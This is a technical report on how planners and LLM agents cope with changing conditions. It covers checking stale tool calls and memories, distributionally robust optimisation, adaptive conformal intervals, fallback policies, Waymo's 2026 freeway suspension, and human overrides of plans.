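Searching the documentation worked only when it contained the answer. Checking the result helped in more cases because it compared what the agent intended with what the service had stored, as a residual compares a forecast with an outcome. However, it took 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was current. A service can make checking easier by returning the stored record after every change. Doing so raised success from 45% to 79%.

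Evaluations can miss this problem if researchers write the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues supplied a history that included a check of the saved result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% when they relied on their own experience.

In Ye's experiment, some models did better when told to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored the models by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5 gained only 0.02 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 0.07. The score exaggerates GPT-5.5's practical improvement, because extra calls lower it even when the agent completes the task.

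Software can catch some outdated tool calls. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) compared each call with the tool's current definition and returned any errors to the model for repair. They tested Qwen3.5-9B with renamed fields, outdated examples and irrelevant extra tools.

| Response to the changed interface | Conversations | Single requests |
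|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Ask the model again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Check the call and repair it | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The figure for asking again comes from a separate run, but the differences between runs were small. The method worked well because the checker could detect 65 of the 67 failures on tasks that the model had solved before the change. A similar check would probably catch the old "attendees" field. It would miss a call that is still valid but now means something else, such as one that sets the priority to 1 after 1 has changed from the highest priority to the lowest.

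Outdated facts in an agent's memory are harder to catch because there is no current definition to compare them with. Agents often retrieve memories by relevance to the request, but *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can still be highly relevant. New information may also invalidate a memory without mentioning it. For example, if a user says they have moved to another city, the agent's notes on their commute and favourite restaurants may be out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such changes, and *PACMI* reports that they often fail to. *PACMI* proposes recording which evidence each memory depends on, so that a change prompts a review of related memories while the old ones are kept as history.

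An agent may also skip a check because it has other uses for its limited actions. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing a rule that no longer applied. Agents rarely looked up the rule's source when they could make only two of six possible checks, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they could make four.

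## Planning in advance for conditions the data do not cover

The corrections described so far start after conditions have changed and new outcomes have arrived. A planner can also prepare for change by choosing actions that would perform acceptably under conditions its data do not cover. These actions usually give somewhat worse results than the best available plan while conditions stay the same.

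### Choosing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution fitted to past data with an ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which a plan must perform acceptably. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the problem as

min over x of [max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]],

where x is the action, Z the uncertain quantity, ℓ the loss and 𝒫 the ambiguity set. For each action, the planner finds the distribution in the set that gives the highest expected loss. It then picks the action for which that loss is lowest.

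The answer depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. Herbert Scarf pioneered the approach in 1958 by solving the newsvendor problem when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For the shop, his rule gives an order of 104, which earns at least 502 a day on average whatever the shape of the distribution. The order for normal demand is 105, so not knowing the shape hardly changes the order. But every distribution in Scarf's set has a mean of 100, so the rule offers almost no protection if the mean falls to 60.

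The shop could instead allow for any level of demand becoming up to twice as likely as in its records. In the worst case, only the worse half of its recorded days would occur, and the best order for those days is about 90.

The shop could also list the two means it considers possible, 60 and 100. Any order earns more when demand is higher, so the worst case is always 60 and the formula recommends 65. That order loses 136 a day for as long as demand stays at 100. If the shop minimises its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case profit, it orders about 86.

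| What the shop guards against | Order | Regret if the mean is 100 | Regret if the mean is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | 0 | 104 |
| Any distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 | 104 | 0 | 100 |
| Any level of demand becoming up to twice as likely | 90 | 24 | 47 |
| A mean of 60 or 100, judged by regret | 86 | 36 | 36 |
| A mean of 60 or 100, judged by profit | 65 | 136 | 0 |

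### What the protection costs

An order of 86 costs the shop about 36 a day whether or not demand has fallen. An order of 105 costs 104 a day if demand has fallen and nothing if it hasn't. The lower order therefore has the lower expected regret only if the probability that demand has fallen is above about 35%. At a probability of 5%, ordering 105 costs about 5 a day on average, while hedging with an order of 86 still costs about 36.

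The value of ordering 86 instead of 105 also depends on how quickly the shop could correct a mistake. Suppose demand stays at 100 for 250 days and then falls to 60. Ordering 86 costs the shop about 9,000 over the 250 days, then saves it 68 a day until it corrects its orders. The smaller order pays for itself only if the correction takes more than about 130 days. With a CUSUM test that raises the alarm five days after the fall, the shop would lose only about 520 by ordering 105 until then.

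Monitoring therefore works better than a permanent hedge when outcomes arrive daily and the plan is easy to change. A permanent hedge makes more sense for decisions that take months to judge or reverse, such as the size of a warehouse. The shop can also hedge temporarily, as it did when it cut its order to 94 while the evidence for a fall was still inconclusive.

### The Wasserstein ball

Many recent methods define the ambiguity set using a distance between distributions. The planner starts with a central distribution, usually the historical data, and includes every distribution within a radius ε of it. The Wasserstein version uses the earth mover's distance mentioned earlier, which is how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Lowering every day's demand by 40 moves the distribution a distance of 40. A Wasserstein set can include distributions with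 levels of demand that the shop has never had, whereas a set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence contains only reweightings of outcomes already in the central distribution.

The standard way to set the radius is to make it just large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability (reviewed in Guo, 2026, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*). With N observations, this radius shrinks as 1/√N for one or two uncertain quantities, and as N^(−1/m) for m > 2 quantities. With 20 quantities, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

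A radius set this way allows only for sampling error in a stable regime. The shop's 400 days of records typically lie about 1.3 units from the true distribution, whereas the fall to 60 moves demand by 40. More data from the old regime would shrink the radius without making a fall any less likely. To guard against a shift, the planner has to choose the radius from other evidence, such as how far demand moved in past changes.

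Even a large enough radius may leave the plan unchanged. If demand can take any value and the loss consists of straight pieces, as the shop's does, then

worst-case expected loss = expected loss under the central distribution + ε · L,

where L is the steepest slope of the loss. For the shop, each missing customer can cost up to 10 in revenue, so L is 10 and the worst-case profit from 105 units is 523 − 10ε. The same 10ε comes off the profit of every other order, so the best order remains 105 for any radius. The larger radius makes only the profit forecast more cautious.

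In 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems, Guo found that balls more likely to contain the true distribution did not lead to better decisions. Balls with an average radius of 10.0 contained it 95.5% of the time and those with an average radius of 26.6 did so 99.1% of the time, but the average regret was 1.22 for both. Balls centred on the raw data, with a smaller radius of 6.5, contained it only 91.1% of the time but had an average regret of 0.68. The centre determined which balls had lower regret.

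### Using knowledge of the shift

A planner that has some information about the kind of shift can guard against it while giving up less performance. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, assume that the planner has old records that include outcomes and new inputs that do not. Their method forecasts the quantities a plan depends on, such as travel times, and puts a range around each forecast. It then chooses the plan that performs best if those quantities turn out as badly as the ranges allow.

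The method uses importance weighting to set the width of the ranges. In a simulation, the ranges were meant to contain the true cost 80% of the time. Without weighting, they did so 55% of the time with four inputs and 42% with eight. Weighting raised these figures to 81% and 83%.

Cai and colleagues also show why a general worst-case set can lead to needless caution. Suppose a trader may buy one unit, sell one or do nothing, and acts only when at least 80% sure which way the price will move. The price change equals a signal the trader can see plus noise of the same size. With signals centred on zero, the trader does nothing 60% of the time. If the signals then rise by two standard deviations and the trader knows that only the signals have changed, the share falls to 12%, because stronger signals make the direction clearer. A trader who instead guards against every shift of that size does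 nothing over 95% of the time.

The usual limits of importance weighting still apply. If the relation between signals and prices has also changed, the confident trader could lose money on most trades.

Two 2026 papers try to adjust the ambiguity set automatically. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict the set from current conditions, because a radius suited to volatile periods is too cautious in calm ones. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses diagnostics of past forecasts to move the set towards the true distribution. *3D-Learning* (2026) instead trains the forecaster to minimise the worst-case loss of the resulting decisions.

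Guo's experiments suggest that adapting to recent outcomes is safer than predicting the set from context. In a simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt shift, a fixed rule for the radius kept the true distribution inside the ball only 59% of the time and never recovered. A rule that gave recent errors more weight recovered after 292 observations, and one that adjusted the radius after every miss recovered after 123. Both ended with coverage close to the 95% target.

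Results were worse when a network predicted the centre of the ball from context. The ball contained the true distribution 95% of the time within the range of the training data, 76% in an unfamiliar range and 19% when the network was a poor match for the process. Ignoring the context gave 95%, 96% and 69% in the same tests, and lower average regret. These figures depend on an approximate measure of distance, but the differences are large. A network that sets the level of caution also becomes outdated once conditions leave its training range.

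### Robust plans over many steps

A robust Markov decision process applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. Instead of a single transition model, it has a set of distributions over next states, 𝒫(s, a), for each state and action. It defines the value of a state by

V(s) = max over a of [min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · V(s′)]].

A planner can solve this equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side for every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the guesses converge. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed this method in 2005. It requires rectangularity, which means the worst case at one state and action does not restrict the worst case at any other.

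Rectangularity can make plans very cautious. Suppose a delivery rover has to cross ten streets and has a 99% chance of making each crossing, or 90% if the crossing is icy. It completes the route 90% of the time in normal conditions and 82% if one crossing is icy. The robust equation assumes that all ten may be icy at once, which gives 35%. If the rover must have at least an 80% chance of arriving, the planner would reject the route, even though it meets that requirement when no more than one crossing is icy.

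A set that allowed only one icy crossing would be more realistic but harder to use, because the worst case at each crossing would depend on all the others. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard without restrictions on the set. Designers therefore often keep rectangularity and shrink the individual sets, which makes the plan less cautious but also less protected against a severe change at a single crossing.

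### Intervals that widen after misses

Prediction intervals are another way to express caution, and conformal prediction builds them from past errors. Suppose the shop forecasts demand of 100 units, and 90% of its past forecasts were off by at most 33 units. Its 90% interval for tomorrow is then 67 to 133. If tomorrow's demand comes from the same distribution as past demand, the interval will contain it about 90% of the time. If mean demand fell to 60, the same interval would contain demand on only 36% of days.

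Adaptive conformal inference corrects for this by changing the interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update a working miss rate α_t by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is now a step size. The next interval covers all errors up to the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of past errors. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. The table follows the shop after demand falls, assuming that it keeps its old forecast and its old record of errors.

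| Day | Working miss rate | Interval | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 67–133 | 62 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 62–138 | 55 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 48–152 | 66 | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | 51–149 | 47 | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Every value | 61 | Hit |

A rate at or below zero produces an interval that contains every value and so cannot miss. The rate therefore cannot fall much further, and for a similar reason it cannot rise far above 1. Because it stays within these limits, misses and hits must balance in the long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that over T days

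|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes. Over 1,000 days, the shop's share of misses would be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound is 18 points, although actual results can be much better. In their stock-market data, fixed intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to the target.

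A large step size reacts faster but keeps the intervals moving when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this instability is unavoidable. They require the share of misses to approach its target at least as fast as T^(−β). The smallest possible total error in the day-to-day probability of a miss, when the data are in fact stable, then grows as

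T^max(1/2, β).

The requirement raises this growth rate only when β exceeds ½, because learning the distribution already produces an error of order √T. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where the total error grows in proportion to T, so the average error never shrinks. Gui and colleagues reach the lowest possible rate by using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the long-run limit is about to be violated.

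Other work speeds up the response to a shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method whose step size can be chosen without knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one that also revises the past errors it uses to build intervals, while keeping the long-run guarantee.

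### Why coverage does not ensure good decisions

A shop could meet a long-run guarantee of 90% coverage exactly by using intervals that include every possible value on nine days out of ten and no values on the tenth. Those intervals would be useless for deciding how much to order. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a particular day's interval is right, although *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often read it that way.

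A sensible interval can also lead to a bad order. If the shop keeps forecasting 100 after demand falls to 60, it needs an interval of about 34 to 166 to contain demand on 90% of days. Planning for the worst value in that interval means ordering 34, which earns about 195 a day on average. That is only slightly more than the 179 from the outdated order of 105, and far less than the 283 from an order of 65.

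An order of 34 suits a shop that wants a minimum profit it can rely on most days. It earns at least 204 on 90% of days, whereas an order of 65 earns less than 84 on the worst 10% of days. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that combining prediction sets with a worst-case rule is the right approach for a decision-maker who wants a result that holds with high probability. A shop that wants the highest average profit needs to know the 60th percentile of demand, which a prediction interval does not identify.

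Optimisation can also make prediction intervals unreliable for the chosen action, even when each interval is usually right. Suppose a courier has an interval for the travel time on each of ten routes, and each interval is too optimistic on a different tenth of days. Each is right 90% of the time, but one is wrong every day. If that error makes its route look fastest, a planner that always picks the fastest-looking route will rely on a wrong interval every day. This is another example of the optimiser's curse. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore requires coverage of the outcome of the action actually chosen, and the goal of *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) is to provide guarantees for each action taken.

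*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) adjusts decisions directly, without using the intervals. A robot might slow down after a near miss and speed up gradually after safe trips, so that its average risk stays below a limit. This controls the risk the operator cares about, but the method still learns from near misses only after they happen. It is unsuitable where a single failure would be unacceptable.

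### Limiting the damage when no model is reliable

All these methods require choosing an ambiguity set, a target or a measure of loss. When nobody can say what the next regime might look like, an organisation can still limit how much it could lose before it notices the change.

Shorter commitments let a planner change course sooner. Suppose the shop signs 90-day contracts for 105 units a day, and demand falls to 60 at a random point in a contract. Even if the shop notices immediately, it has to keep buying for 45 days on average and loses about 4,700. With weekly contracts it loses about 360. If such a fall happens once every 250 days, switching to weekly contracts is worth up to about 17 a day, or 0.16 a unit. Replanning more often does not reduce these losses if the planner keeps using the same outdated model.

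An exposure limit caps how much a planning system can lose before the outcomes of its decisions are known. Suppose a company that buys and resells homes can afford to lose $20 million, a bad forecasting error costs $20,000 a home, and each home takes four months to sell. The company should own at most 1,000 unsold homes, so it can buy about eight a day. Zillow was buying about 105 a day when its forecasts failed. The assumed size of a bad error should come from past failures or other markets, because the model's own estimate may be too low, which would make the limit too high.

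A fallback policy is a simple rule that takes over when the main plan is in doubt. For example, the shop could order 5 units more than its average daily demand over the past seven days. When demand is stable, this rule's regret is between 5 and 6 a day, because a seven-day average is noisy. After demand falls, the rule adjusts fully within a week. Its regret is much lower than that of a permanent order of 86, but it works only if the shop records the customers it turns away.

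Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization*, built a fallback into the optimiser. Their planner chooses routes through a network of 45 junctions using 200 pieces of context, such as the weather and the time of day. For comparison, it also has the single route that was best on average in the training data. They score a policy by

1 − (its cost − cost with perfect foresight) / (cost of the fixed route − cost with perfect foresight).

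A score of zero means the policy matched the fixed route, and a negative score means it did worse. The planner maximises the worst-case score over an ambiguity set. It can always guarantee zero by taking the fixed route, so it departs from that route only where the context is informative enough to justify the risk.

With no shift, this planner did about as well as an ordinary planner and two standard robust planners. When the researchers raised average travel times by random amounts of up to 50%, it did better than the fixed route in at least three quarters of the trials, while the other three planners did worse than the fixed route in nearly as many. With increases of up to 60%, its median score was still 4%. The standard robust planners guarded against bad travel times but still treated the context as reliable.

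The test favoured all the robust planners because Poursoltani and colleagues tuned the amount of caution on data with a different shift of similar size, which a planner facing its first shift would not have. The method also took about ten times as long to train. Still, the result supports keeping a simple plan available and measuring the main plan against it.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

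An organisation can also stop operating in some conditions and continue in others. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, suspended its freeway rides. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three of its cars had driven into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

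Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets that day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian order did not apply. It continued to offer rides on city streets. The restriction was much broader than the problem, since most stretches of freeway have no construction. But the cars had failed to recognise active construction zones, whereas a car can reliably detect whether it is on a freeway.

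When an operator withdraws a system from difficult conditions, it usually stops collecting the evidence needed to show that the problem is over. A courier's planner that routes around a closed bridge, for example, gets no data showing that the bridge has reopened. Waymo avoided this by continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Californian restriction will last until the company shows that it has corrected the faults.

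The case also shows why it matters who can order a stop. The department said that similar incidents had occurred in May, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Any changes made after the first halt were not enough, and a regulator had to set a condition for resuming.

### When people override a plan

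People can act on information that has not yet reached the data. If the shop's manager sees a competitor opening across the street, they can cut the order to 65 at once. This saves 104 a day until the statistical alarm goes off if demand has fallen, but loses 136 a day if it has not, so the manager needs to be right more than 57% of the time for the cut to be worthwhile. A cut to 86 saves 68 a day or loses 36, which lowers that threshold to about 35%. A partial override is the better choice when the evidence is weak.

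An override is most useful when it rests on information the model lacks. For example, a manager may have seen the new competitor, or may know something about a newly launched product that is not yet in the records. But a manager who has only the sales figures used by the model has no such advantage, and may mistake an ordinary bad week for a fall in demand.

Baek and colleagues found a similar trade-off in inventory tests where a language model, rather than a person, altered the formula's orders. The changes raised the score when mean demand fell and lowered it when demand was steady. Managers may also override a model to pursue another goal. If the press reports about Zillow are right, its managers bid above the model's prices to win more homes, which added to the losses.

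For routine changes, an organisation can require a stated reason for each override, which makes it harder to act on a hunch. The authority to suspend a system needs different rules, because someone who suspects a dangerous fault should not have to prove it first. A tested fallback makes suspension easier because the business can keep operating without the optimiser. The organisation should also record what the system would have done, so that it can compare this with the actual results and judge whether intervening was the better decision.
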